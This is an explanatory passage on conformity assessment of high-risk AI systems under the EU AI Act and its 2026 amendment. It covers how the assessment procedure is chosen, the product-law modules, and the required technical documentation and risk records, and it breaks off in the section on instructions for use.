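# Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems: its stages, its documents and how the results combine

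## What conformity assessment is, what it checks and who takes part

Conformity assessment is the process of checking whether something meets set requirements and stating the result. Makers of toys, lifts and medical devices have long had to go through it before selling in the European Union. The EU is now extending it to artificial intelligence, so the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that sorts job applications, will have to show that the system meets certain legal requirements before it goes on sale or into use. These requirements come from the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the same two institutions amended in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This report follows EU law because it sets out the procedure for AI in binding detail, while international standards describe conformity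 assessment in general terms that would suit any country.

### The legal definition

Article 3(20) of the Act, which the European Commission reproduces in *Article 3* of its online edition, defines conformity assessment as "the process of demonstrating whether" a high-risk AI system fulfils the essential requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15). The word "whether" means that an assessment can end in failure. Because the process involves "demonstrating" conformity, even a safe system may not pass if its provider cannot produce the evidence.

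Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that, in practice, the assessment can go slightly beyond the definition and also cover some of the provider's duties in Section 3 of the same chapter. The main duty is to have a quality management system, meaning documented policies and procedures for building, testing and monitoring the provider's AI systems.

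An audit is a way of gathering evidence, though people often use the word loosely for conformity assessment as a whole. An auditor can check against a company's own policy or against a law, without reaching a verdict on a product. A benchmark is narrower. It gives a score on a fixed set of tasks, usually so that people can compare models. If a system for reading X-rays gets 92% of a public test set right, that figure counts for little in a conformity assessment until someone has established what accuracy the intended purpose requires and whether the test set represents the patients on whom hospitals will use the system.

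The Act itself contains another exercise with a similar name, the fundamental rights impact assessment. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, carries it out. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* that the duty applies to public authorities that use high-risk systems and to anyone who uses them to evaluate creditworthiness or set insurance prices. Neither this exercise nor the conformity assessment replaces the other. The deployer considers the people its own use will affect, while the provider assesses the system against its intended purpose, often before knowing who the customers will be.

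### The general sequence

The steps of a conformity assessment are much the same for a lift as for an AI system. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publish joint standards as ISO/IEC, describe them in ISO/IEC 17000. Their committee on conformity assessment adopted this "functional approach" in 2001, and the current edition (ISO/IEC, 2020) added "decision" to the defined terms. A later draft standard, ISO/IEC 17067 (ISO/IEC, 2025), explains each step more fully. The Act does not use the ISO/IEC names for most of the steps, so the last column of the table gives the nearest match.

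| Stage | What it takes in | What it produces | Nearest place in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The requirements, the system and its intended purpose | A plan, samples and the documents needed for checking | Article 43 (choice of procedure); Article 11 and Annex IV (technical documentation) |
| Determination | The plan, samples and documents | Test results, audit findings and other evidence | Annex VI, points 2 to 4; Annex VII, points 3.2 and 4.3 to 4.5 |
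| Review | The evidence, and the way the assessors gathered it | A view on whether the evidence is adequate, sometimes a recommendation | No separate provision; implicit in Annexes VI and VII |
| Decision | The outcome of the review | A conclusion that fulfilment has or has not been demonstrated | Annex VII, points 3.2 and 4.6; implicit in Annex VI |
| Attestation | A positive decision | A statement of conformity | Article 44 (certificate); Article 47 (EU declaration of conformity); Article 48 (CE marking) |
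| Surveillance | The existing statement and fresh evidence | Grounds for keeping or withdrawing the statement | Annex VII, point 5; Article 72 (post-market monitoring); Article 43(4) (new assessment after a substantial modification) |

ISO/IEC call the decision the defining activity of conformity assessment. Testing, inspection and auditing all belong to determination, and their results hold only for the items or evidence examined. A statement of conformity can cover the entire object, including parts nobody examined. Review and decision are therefore needed to judge whether the sample supports the larger claim, and one person may do both at the same time.

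Attestation is called declaration when the provider issues it and certification when an independent body does. Surveillance is optional in the general scheme, since a statement can expire and the assessment start again. The term can be confused with "market surveillance", in which public authorities police products.

### Which systems count as high-risk

Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment under the Act. Article 6 provides two ways of becoming one.

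Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation do not count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

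The AI Act treats products differently depending on which section of Annex I covers them. For products in Section A, such as toys and medical devices, the provider applies the Act's requirements within the existing product assessment. For those in Section B, which includes vehicles and civil aviation, the Act leaves assessment almost entirely to the sector's own rules. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026, so older guides that treat industrial robots as a standard case for the Act's procedure are out of date.

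Article 6(2) works through use. Annex III lists eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- access to essential public and private services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within each area the annex names particular uses. Scoring exams, filtering CVs and rating people's credit are typical.

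A system on that list is not classed as high-risk under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. This exemption covers limited roles, such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, or preparing material for someone else's assessment. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies. The provider decides whether its system is exempt, must document its reasoning before the system reaches the market, and must register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish that registration. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament briefing (Niestadt, 2026), reports that the EU's data protection authorities and civil society groups objected. The final text keeps the registration but shortens the form. Registration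 matters because it is one of the few ways outsiders can see that a provider has exempted its own system.

### The essential requirements

Article 8 obliges the provider to meet all the other requirements, in light of the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The others are these:

- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider identifies, evaluates and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life.
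- **Article 10, data:** training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- **Article 11, technical documentation:** a file must show that the system complies and let authorities and notified bodies check that it does.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system must log events automatically while it runs.
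- **Article 13, transparency:** deployers must receive instructions that let them interpret the output and use it properly.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** people must be able to understand, override and stop the system.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system must reach an appropriate level of each and hold it consistently.

Hardly any of these requirements have numerical thresholds. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without defining it, which is understandable in a law that covers both exam scoring and border control. But ISO/IEC advise that, where applicable, requirements for conformity assessment should state results together with "limiting values and tolerances", so that different assessors reach the same answer. The Act's articles do not meet that advice on their own, and the EU fills the gap with a method that predates the Act.

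### The product-safety model behind the procedure

Since 2008 the EU has built most of its product-safety law on a common template, the New Legislative Framework. Legislators write broad requirements and standards organisations work out the technical detail. The manufacturer takes responsibility for the product and signs a declaration that it meets the requirements. Independent bodies assess the product only where legislators consider it risky enough.

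Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, trace the framework to two legal acts. Regulation 765/2008 set up a system where private bodies assess products and a single public accreditation body in each country assesses and monitors those bodies. Decision 768/2008 supplied standard definitions, duties for businesses and eight model procedures, called modules A to H. Much of the AI Act follows this pattern, and its procedure for assessment by a notified body largely mirrors a variant called H1. The Commission borrowed the pattern because it foresaw, even before drafting the Act, that AI inside an already regulated product might otherwise face two separate assessments.

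Conformity assessment is an imperfect fit for high-risk AI because it comes from product-safety law, which developed around physical injury, whereas much of Annex III concerns unfair treatment by an employer, a bank or the state. Jacobs and colleagues question whether procedures designed for other products suit AI-specific risks. They also report a broader criticism from scholars that the Act entrusts assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess.

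Harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The Commission asks the European standardisation organisations to write a standard, and once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, following it creates a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities and notified bodies must then treat the requirements it covers as met unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption covers only those requirements, so following a standard on data quality creates no presumption about human oversight. Using a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use one must show that its own solution meets the requirements. If there are no suitable standards, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which have the same effect. Delays to the AI standards have already changed the law's timetable.

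### Who takes part

The **provider** develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Its main duties are to prepare the documents, run or commission the checks, and sign the declaration. When an AI system is a safety component of a product in Section A of Annex I, the product's manufacturer counts as the provider under the Act. ISO/IEC calls the provider's checks "first-party" activities, even if the provider hires an outside consultant to do them.

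The **deployer** uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. Deployers have no formal role in the provider's assessment, but much of it concerns what they will need, such as usable instructions and a workable way to oversee the system.

A **notified body** is an independent organisation, often a private company, that carries out third-party assessments. Each country's **notifying authority** assesses such organisations, designates them, notifies them to the Commission and then monitors them. The national **accreditation body** formally confirms that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in a given kind of work. Accreditation does not cover the AI systems that an assessment body assesses. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems without a notified body.

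Once a system is on the market, a national **market surveillance authority** oversees it. The authority can demand the documentation, investigate, and order the provider to correct or withdraw the system. A provider's self-assessment has force in large part because the authority may check it later.

The 2026 amendment gave the **AI Office**, part of the European Commission, exclusive supervision of two groups of AI systems, with several exceptions. The first group is systems whose provider, or another company in the same undertaking, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The second is systems that are, or are built into, very large online platforms or search engines. If a system in either group is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is also responsible for that assessment, which the Commission entrusts to notified bodies acting on its behalf.

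### When the duty begins

As of December 2026, no provider is yet required to carry out this assessment. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay: standards, common specifications and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities. They considered that keeping the old dates would have raised compliance costs more than was justified. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but it carried out no separate impact assessment, calling the amendments technical. Several business representatives had asked for a later start, while NGOs and individual citizens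 disputed the need for a delay.

The Commission's proposal would have started the transition period only after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with the present dates as the latest possible dates. The legislature chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around them, but the dates will not move again automatically if the standards are unfinished.

Some high-risk systems in use will not have passed an assessment when the requirements start to apply. If a provider has lawfully placed at least one unit of a type and model on the market before then, it may keep supplying that model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

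## Choosing the assessment procedure

Article 43 of the AI Act determines whether the provider alone checks a high-risk system before it reaches the market or a notified body checks it too. This depends mainly on which annex the system falls under, and a provider can work it out by answering four questions in order.

1. Is the system high-risk because of a product in Section B of Annex I, such as a car, an aircraft or, since July 2026, a machine? Then Article 43 does not apply, and the provider looks to the sector's own law.
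2. Does a law in Section A of Annex I cover the system, as with toys, lifts and medical devices? Then the provider follows the procedure in that law, with additions from the AI Act.
3. Is it a biometric system under point 1 of Annex III? Then the provider may assess it alone only after applying harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise a notified body must take part.
4. Does it fall under points 2 to 8 of Annex III? Then the provider assesses it alone.

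The order matters because a system can fit more than one description. For example, software that ranks emergency patients by urgency is listed in Annex III and may also be a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) now gives the product's own procedure priority in such cases. The European Commission's official web version, *Article 43*, still shows the wording from before this amendment, but only paragraph 3 is out of date.

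### Biometric systems

Point 1 of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by their biometric data) and emotion recognition. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the definitions that determine which systems point 1 covers. A remote identification system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Checking a traveller's face against the photo in their own passport is biometric verification, which point 1 excludes.

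The provider of a biometric system has a choice if it has applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications. It may use internal control under Annex VI, in which it assesses its own quality management system and technical documentation, or it may have a notified body assess both under Annex VII. Article 43(1) removes that choice in four situations:

- Neither harmonised standards nor common specifications are available.
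- Harmonised standards exist, but the provider has applied them only in part or not at all.
- Common specifications exist in place of missing standards, but the provider has not applied them.
- A standard's published reference carries a restriction. The provider then needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

A provider cannot control whether standards are missing or restricted, but it can choose whether to follow those that exist. In most areas, a provider that uses its own method instead only has to prove more, but a biometric provider that does so loses the right to assess itself. This rule makes some sense, because the provider would otherwise choose, run and mark the test for a system that may identify people in a crowd.

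For now, the choice of procedure is decided by which standards are missing. EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems, became applicable on 14 October 2026 after the Commission published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. But *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies that adopted it, links the standard especially to Article 17, in Section 3 of the Act's Chapter III. The choice in Article 43(1) depends on standards for the essential requirements in Section 2, so a provider could follow EN 18286 fully and still need a notified body.

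The rules are less clear when standards exist for only some essential requirements. For products, the amended Article 43(3) expressly requires standards "covering all requirements" in Section 2, but Article 43(1), the biometric rule, has no such phrase. Jacobs and colleagues still read Article 43(1) strictly, so that a provider must use Annex VII unless standards or specifications are available and it applies them fully. This is the safer assumption for a company planning its assessment, because choosing the wrong procedure would mean starting again.

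Suppose a company sells stadiums a system for spotting banned supporters. Cameras at the gates capture every face, and software compares each one with a database. This is remote biometric identification, and no product law in Section A covers the software. As long as there are no standards for the essential requirements, the company must follow the Annex VII procedure. It may choose any notified body designated for both remote biometric identification (AIB 0201) and AI that processes images and video (AIH 0204), under the codes that the European Union introduced in 2026.

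The company could not choose its assessor in two variations of this example. If it designed the system for a police force to search recorded footage, a market surveillance authority would act as the notified body. The same applies to systems intended for immigration and asylum authorities and for EU institutions. If the company built the stadium system on its own general-purpose model, it would apply to the Commission, whose AI Office supervises such systems, and would pay the notified body that the Commission appointed.

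The company could still use internal control. If standards for all the essential requirements are in place when the rules start to apply in December 2027, the company can apply them in full and assess its own system.

### The other Annex III systems

Providers of systems under points 2 to 8 must use internal control, whether or not they have applied any standards. They can hire an outside auditor for a second opinion, but the audit does not make the procedure a third-party assessment.

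For example, a recruitment tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates falls under employment in Annex III (point 4). Because the tool profiles individuals, its provider cannot claim the exemption in Article 6(3), and no product law in Section A covers it. The provider therefore uses the internal control procedure.

If the provider uses none of the available standards and measures bias between men and women with its own method, the procedure stays the same. The provider must justify that method in the technical documentation without a presumption of conformity. The first outsider to examine the justification may be a market surveillance authority, after the tool has begun sorting applicants.

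Jacobs and colleagues see another weakness in Annex VI, which requires the provider to assess its quality management system only once. Under Annex VII, the notified body keeps checking that system after approving it. A provider using Annex VI must still monitor its product in use, but nobody outside the company routinely checks whether the monitoring works.

The Commission can change the rule without new legislation by adopting a delegated act, a legal measure that amends specified parts of a law. Under Article 43(6), it can use such an act to bring systems under points 2 to 8 within all or part of Annex VII. It must consider how well internal control prevents or minimises risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra work. The European Parliament or the Council can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can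 extend that period by another three months. A change before 2028 looks unlikely, because the Commission will have little evidence about internal control until providers have used it.

### Modules A to H

For products, the Act uses older procedures, most of them based on the eight modules in Decision 768/2008/EC. Each module covers the design of a product, its production or both.

| Module | How it works |
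|---|---|
| A | The manufacturer checks design and production itself. |
| B | A notified body examines the design, usually with a specimen, and approves it as a "type". |
| C | The manufacturer ensures that its products match the approved type. |
| D | A notified body approves and monitors the quality system for production. |
| E | A notified body approves and monitors the quality system for final inspection and testing. |
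| F | A notified body checks the finished products. |
| G | A notified body examines a single product, typically a one-off. |
| H | A notified body approves and monitors a quality system that runs from design to final testing. |

Variants such as A1 and C2 bring the total to sixteen. Module B covers only design, so a manufacturer has to combine it with a module for production. Under B plus C, a notified body approves the type and the manufacturer then handles production on its own. A product that must go through B plus C still counts as needing a third-party assessment, because module B requires one.

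Annex VII resembles module H1, which adds a separate design examination to module H. Under H1, a notified body approves the manufacturer's quality system, examines the product's design and returns to check that the quality system is working. Under Annex VII, the notified body does the same but examines the technical documentation instead of the design.

Type examination, used in modules B plus C, works well when a design stays fixed but the units produced may vary. With software, every copy is identical and the design changes at each update, so a procedure that looks closely at the organisation making the changes is a better fit.

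### Products under Section A

Article 1, point 19, of the 2026 regulation replaces Article 43(3) of the AI Act in full, changing the rule for the eleven laws now in Section A of Annex I. The provider still follows the procedure in the relevant product law, and the essential requirements of the AI Act still form part of that assessment. The quality management system that Article 17 requires must now also be assessed, so more of Annex VII applies.

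| Part of Annex VII | Subject | Applied to products under the 2024 text | Applies under the 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point 3 | Assessment of the quality management system | No | Yes |
| Points 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5 | Examination of the technical documentation, and tests of the system | Yes | Yes |
| Point 4.6, fifth paragraph | Retraining before a new application, if the training data fall short | Yes | Yes |
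| Point 5 | Surveillance of the approved quality management system | No | Yes |

The rest of Annex VII deals mainly with applications and certificates. It does not apply, presumably because the product laws have their own rules on both. A manufacturer can add what Article 17 requires to the quality management system it already runs under product law, so it does not need a second one.

Notified bodies that already work under a Section A law may also assess the AI requirements if they have been checked against certain criteria in the AI Act. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for products take effect.

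Software that analyses scans and recommends treatment belongs to class III, the highest risk class under the Medical Devices Regulation, if a wrong recommendation could cause death or irreversible harm, as Jacobs and colleagues explain. The software is itself a product covered by a Section A law that requires assessment by a notified body, so it is a high-risk AI system.

The manufacturer of the device can choose between two procedures in the device regulation. The first, in Annex IX, assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. The second combines a type examination under Annex X with verification under Annex XI. In both, the notified body must also check compliance with the essential requirements of the AI Act and apply the parts of that Act's Annex VII listed above. These additions fit more easily into Annex IX, because its structure is much like that of Annex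 VII. From 2 August 2028, the manufacturer therefore goes through one assessment under device law that includes the AI requirements.

A one-step difference in device class can determine whether software is high-risk under Article 6(1). Software in class I, the lowest, normally needs no notified body, so it is not high-risk, while class IIa software using the same kind of model does need one and is high-risk.

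The last part of the new paragraph requires the provider of a system that appears in both annexes to use the procedure in the product law. Emergency triage software would go through internal control if only Annex III applied, but under this rule it goes to a notified body if its device class requires one.

The rule could also work in the other direction, because it refers to systems that a Section A law covers, whether or not that law requires a third-party assessment. On a literal reading, emotion recognition software in the lowest device class would follow a procedure without a notified body, even though point 1 of Annex III would require one while standards are missing. It is doubtful that the legislature intended this, since the imported parts of Annex VII presuppose a notified body.

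### When a manufacturer can avoid a third party

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards to all the relevant requirements. The amended Article 43(3) keeps that option only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover every essential requirement in the AI Act.

A toymaker that follows the harmonised toy standards can normally use module A without involving an outside body. To use module A for a ride-on car with an AI system that brakes before obstacles, it would also have to follow a full set of AI standards. Until those exist, it has to use modules B plus C and send the car to a notified body.

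That result is hard to reconcile with a sentence the European Union added to the same paragraph, under which manufacturers need not choose a third-party procedure "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system", unless the product law requires it. Yet the AI system is what prevents the toymaker from using module A. The explicit condition about standards probably prevails, because the recital explaining the change describes manufacturers as relying on harmonised standards for both laws. The conflict should disappear once AI standards are complete.

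Whether the toy car's braking system is high-risk at all depends on how Article 6(1) is read. The article covers only products that must undergo a third-party assessment, and a toymaker that uses standards does not need one. Read literally, it would exclude the system. But Jacobs and colleagues argue that Article 43(3) lays down conditions for high-risk systems whose manufacturers avoid a third party by using standards, and those conditions would have no purpose if such systems were never high-risk. They conclude that classification should assume the manufacturer has used no standards. The adopted text supports this conclusion, since it expressly keeps the standards option open for products containing a high-risk AI system.

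The amendment does narrow Article 6(1) for some radio equipment that needs a third-party assessment solely because it might disturb the radio spectrum or cause electromagnetic interference. If there is no effect on health and safety, that assessment no longer counts towards classifying the AI inside the equipment as high-risk.

Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system for all Section A products, but does not specify who carries it out when a manufacturer lawfully works without a notified body. Presumably the manufacturer does, as under internal control.

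### Gaps in the product laws

Jacobs and colleagues compared the laws and showed how much the available procedures vary between products. Their table lists every procedure in the AI Act and the Section A laws against every product category, and marks which procedures a manufacturer of each product may use. Numbers beside the marks show which modules belong together and which are alternatives. Each of the eight modules is available for at least one product. H1, the module most similar to Annex VII, is rarely available; they name lifts and cableways as the exceptions.

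The study analyses legal texts, so it establishes what manufacturers may do, but not which options they choose or how thoroughly notified bodies work. It went to press before the amendment appeared in the Official Journal and still treats machinery as a Section A product. It also describes module A1 as not requiring a third party, because manufacturers can normally use an accredited in-house test body. According to a note to the study's own table, however, the law on recreational boats rules out in-house bodies, so some boats that the study excludes from the high-risk category may belong in it.

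Jacobs and colleagues' most specific finding is a gap in the rules for custom-made medical devices. The Medical Devices Regulation exempts these devices from third-party assessment, except for class III implantable devices. Without a required third-party assessment, they are not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. Custom-made software could therefore guide life-or-death treatment and belong to the highest device class without being subject to the Act's essential requirements or the provider's other duties under the Act. Jacobs and colleagues suspect an oversight and call for an urgent correction.

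The 2026 amendment did not close the gap left by the exemption for custom-made devices, but the gap is probably narrow. Device law reserves the term "custom-made" for a device produced to a written prescription for a particular patient, which excludes a program that a company sells to many hospitals. The exemption would matter more if developers began tailoring models to individual patients, which is the use Jacobs and colleagues have in mind.

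They also object more broadly to how product laws classify products. Most of these laws predate the AI Act and sort products by familiar dangers such as moving parts or toxic materials. Adding AI to a product in a low-risk category may create new dangers, but it usually changes neither the product's category nor the AI system's status. Recital 64 of the Act acknowledges that product law may not deal with risks specific to AI.

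Legislators can fix this sector by sector. The Machinery Regulation, for example, requires a third-party assessment for safety functions based on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". But that wording does not cover models that stop learning before sale, and Jacobs and colleagues found no comparable requirement in most of the other laws.

### Duplicate requirements, machinery and medical devices

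Manufacturers have mainly worried that two laws would make them prove the same thing twice. Article 2(13), which the European Union added in 2026, lets the Commission limit particular duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products under Section A. The Commission may do this only where the product law already provides equivalent or higher protection on the same point, and the limit must not lower the Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying which systems and duties are affected and under what conditions.

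These acts will shorten the list of things to check, but they will not change who carries out an assessment, because they cannot alter Article 43. For example, if the Commission decided that device law already covered risk management for a group of devices, the notified body would not have to examine it again under Article 9. A rule of this kind already exists for cybersecurity. AI systems that meet the relevant conditions in Regulation 2024/2847, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products, count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

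The legislature went further with machinery, moving it to Section B and so removing it from Article 43 and nearly all the rest of the Act. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, reflecting the essential requirements and the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are AI standards under machinery law, manufacturers can rely on standards under the AI Act to show that they meet the new requirements.

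That deadline gives machinery a firmer timetable than vehicles have. Assessing AI in vehicles against requirements like the Act's depends on future changes to vehicle law, and Jacobs and colleagues found no date for those changes.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the two medical device regulations that would move both to Section B, as with machinery. The proposal is still pending, so the scan-reading program described earlier remains under Article 43(3). If the legislature adopts the move, device law would set the program's AI requirements as well as its assessment procedure, and the level of protection would depend on the requirements the EU writes into that law.

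### Checking the product and checking the organisation

Jacobs and colleagues argue that, for AI, it matters especially whether an assessment examines the organisation behind the system and whether it continues once the system is in use. A system that keeps learning can get worse after the assessors have left, for instance if its own outputs distort the data it later learns from. An opaque model's behaviour may be hard to predict from a single round of tests. Assessors therefore need to know how the provider would notice a problem and respond.

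The 2024 version of Article 43(3) applied the parts of Annex VII on documentation and tests but left out the assessment of the quality management system. If a product law allowed modules B and C, a notified body could therefore approve the AI system without examining the provider's organisation.

The Commission's amending proposal would have added the quality management assessment but deleted the parts on documentation and tests. Jacobs and colleagues warned that, for a product assessed under module H, a notified body could then approve the organisation without examining the AI system.

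The adopted text addresses both versions of the objection by requiring an assessment of the quality management system while keeping the examination of the AI system itself. It also applies point 5 of Annex VII, which provides for continuing surveillance. A lift manufacturer that chooses a type examination must now also let the notified body assess its quality management for AI.

This holds only for products that go to a notified body under Section A. If a manufacturer uses the standards option, no outside body will check the system or the organisation. The delegated acts under Article 2(13) could also limit Article 17, but only where product law protects people equally well.

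Machinery is the harder case because the new Article 43(3) no longer applies to it. Under the Machinery Regulation, the maker of a robot with a self-learning safety function can choose modules B and C, which don't require an audit of the quality management system. The Commission has to reflect Article 17 on quality management in the new machinery requirements, but its mandate to add requirements doesn't allow it to change the modules. A robot maker could therefore be legally required to run a quality management system for its AI that no notified body has to audit.

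## The documents the assessment rests on

Under every procedure in Article 43, the provider must prepare two sets of documents before anyone can check compliance. The first covers the organisation's policies and procedures, which make up its quality management system under Article 17. The second covers a single AI system, and its main part is the technical documentation under Article 11. A company that sells five high-risk systems therefore needs one quality management system and five technical files.

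The assessment needs both the quality management system documents and the technical file. Good procedures prove little if staff ignored them, and good test results for the current version do not show that the company would catch a fault in the next one. The two sets of documents therefore refer to each other. The quality management system sets out how the company tests, and the technical file contains the signed reports of the tests it ran.

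Suppose the company behind the recruitment tool has a rule to repeat its bias tests after every retraining. If the file describes version 3 but the latest bias report covers version 2, the company has broken its own rule, and an assessor would notice only by reading the two sets of documents together. Annex VI makes this kind of comparison part of internal control.

| Document | Subject | Who produces it | When | Who reads it |
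|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management documents (Article 17) | The organisation | Provider | Before and during development | Whoever assesses the provider; authorities |
| Supplier information (Article 25) | One component or model | Supplier | Before the provider completes its file | Provider |
| Risk management records (Article 9) | One system | Provider | From early design until the system retires | Assessors; authorities |
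| Technical documentation (Article 11) | One system | Provider | Before market entry, then kept current | Assessors; authorities |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | One system | Provider | Before market entry | Deployers; assessors |
| Post-market monitoring plan (Article 72) | One system | Provider | Before market entry | Provider's own staff; assessors; authorities |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | One system in operation | The system, automatically | During use | Deployer; provider; authorities |

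The public sees little of this documentation. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documents. Since the 2026 amendment, they make their requests under the Act through the market surveillance authority.

The provider must keep the technical file and the quality management documents for ten years after the system reaches the market. Logs must generally be kept for at least six months. An authority investigating a two-year-old complaint from a rejected applicant may therefore find a full description of the system but no record of what it did with that application.

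### The technical file, item by item

Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the technical file. For a product under Section A of Annex I, the manufacturer prepares a single file that covers both the product law and the AI Act.

Article 11 requires the file to give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess compliance "in a clear and comprehensive form". The Act does not define an inadequate file, so the last column of the table applies this requirement to the recruitment tool.

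| Part of Annex IV | Contents | Main requirement it supports | What would make it inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, version, hardware, links to other systems, user interface, instructions | Articles 8 and 13 | A purpose as vague as "supports HR teams", or a description of an older version |
| 2(a)–(c). Development and design | Development steps, third-party models, logic, assumptions, architecture, computing resources | Articles 9 and 15 | A diagram of the components with no reasons for the design choices |
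| 2(d). Data | Origin, scope, selection, labelling and cleaning of training data | Article 10 | "CVs from clients", with no countries, years or occupations |
| 2(e). Human oversight | The oversight measures needed, and help with interpreting outputs | Articles 13 and 14 | A promise that recruiters decide, with no evidence that they can spot a bad ranking |
| 2(f). Planned changes | Changes fixed in advance, and how the system will stay compliant | Article 15 | "Periodic retraining", with no limits on what may change |
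| 2(g). Validation and testing | Test data, metrics, test logs, dated and signed reports | Articles 9, 10 and 15 | A headline score with no account of the test data |
| 2(h). Cybersecurity | Protective measures | Article 15 | Office IT security only, and nothing on hidden text in a CV that manipulates the model |
| 3. Functioning and control | Limits of performance, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Articles 13 to 15 | One average accuracy figure for all applicants |
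| 4. Metrics | Why the chosen measures suit this system | Article 15 | A metric chosen only because it is common |
| 5. Risk management | The system required by Article 9 | Article 9 | A company policy that names no risk of this tool |
| 6. Changes over the lifetime | Relevant changes the provider has made | Article 11 | Release notes that leave out retraining |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the provider's alternatives | Articles 8 to 15 | A standard's title, without the parts the provider applied |
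| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | None directly | A declaration for a different version |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | The monitoring system and plan | Articles 9 and 72 | No account of what data the provider will collect from employers |

Several entries in the table require judgement. Point 2(b) requires the provider to state what the system optimises for. A tool trained on managers' past hiring decisions optimises for something different from one trained on employees' later performance, though both providers might say their tool ranks candidates by suitability. The provider must also record any trade-offs between requirements. If leaving out postcodes made the ranking slightly less accurate but reduced ethnic bias, the provider should explain in the file how it weighed accuracy against bias.

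Point 4 is a single line in the annex, but a test report with impressive results can still fall short of it. If 5% of applicants are suitable for a job, a tool that rejected everyone would be right 95% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure for this purpose. The provider would do better to report how many suitable applicants the tool misses, and whether it misses more of them in some groups.

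Under point 7 of the annex, a provider that has not applied harmonised standards must instead give "a detailed description of the solutions adopted", according to the copy published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. So far the Commission has published the reference of only one standard under the Act, and that standard covers very little of the essential requirements, so for now every provider has to write this description.

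The file also lacks the declaration in point 8 when the assessment begins, because the provider signs it only after a positive result.

### Risk management records

The description in point 5 does not show what the provider did about any particular risk, so an assessor needs more than that. Article 9 requires a documented process in which the provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimates them for the intended purpose and for foreseeable misuse, and later adds what it learns from monitoring.

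It must then remove or reduce the risks through design as far as technically feasible, before controlling those it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Finally, it must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for each hazard and overall.

For the recruitment tool, one entry might cover the risk that it ranks people lower for gaps in employment, which would disadvantage many women who have cared for children. A useful entry would estimate how often this happens, describe the change the company made to the model, cite the test that measured the effect, and name the person who accepted the remaining difference. An assessor could then follow the risk from its discovery to a test report in the technical file.

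Article 9 requires the provider to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, so the dates of the documents matter. If a threshold first appears in the test report, the provider cannot show that it didn't choose the threshold to fit the result.

Article 9 concerns harm to people such as the applicants, so a general corporate risk register would not satisfy it either. Such registers usually cover harm to the company, such as lawsuits and lost customers.

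### Instructions for use and logs

The provider writes the instructions for use for its customers. Under Article 13 they must cover, among other things:

- the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it
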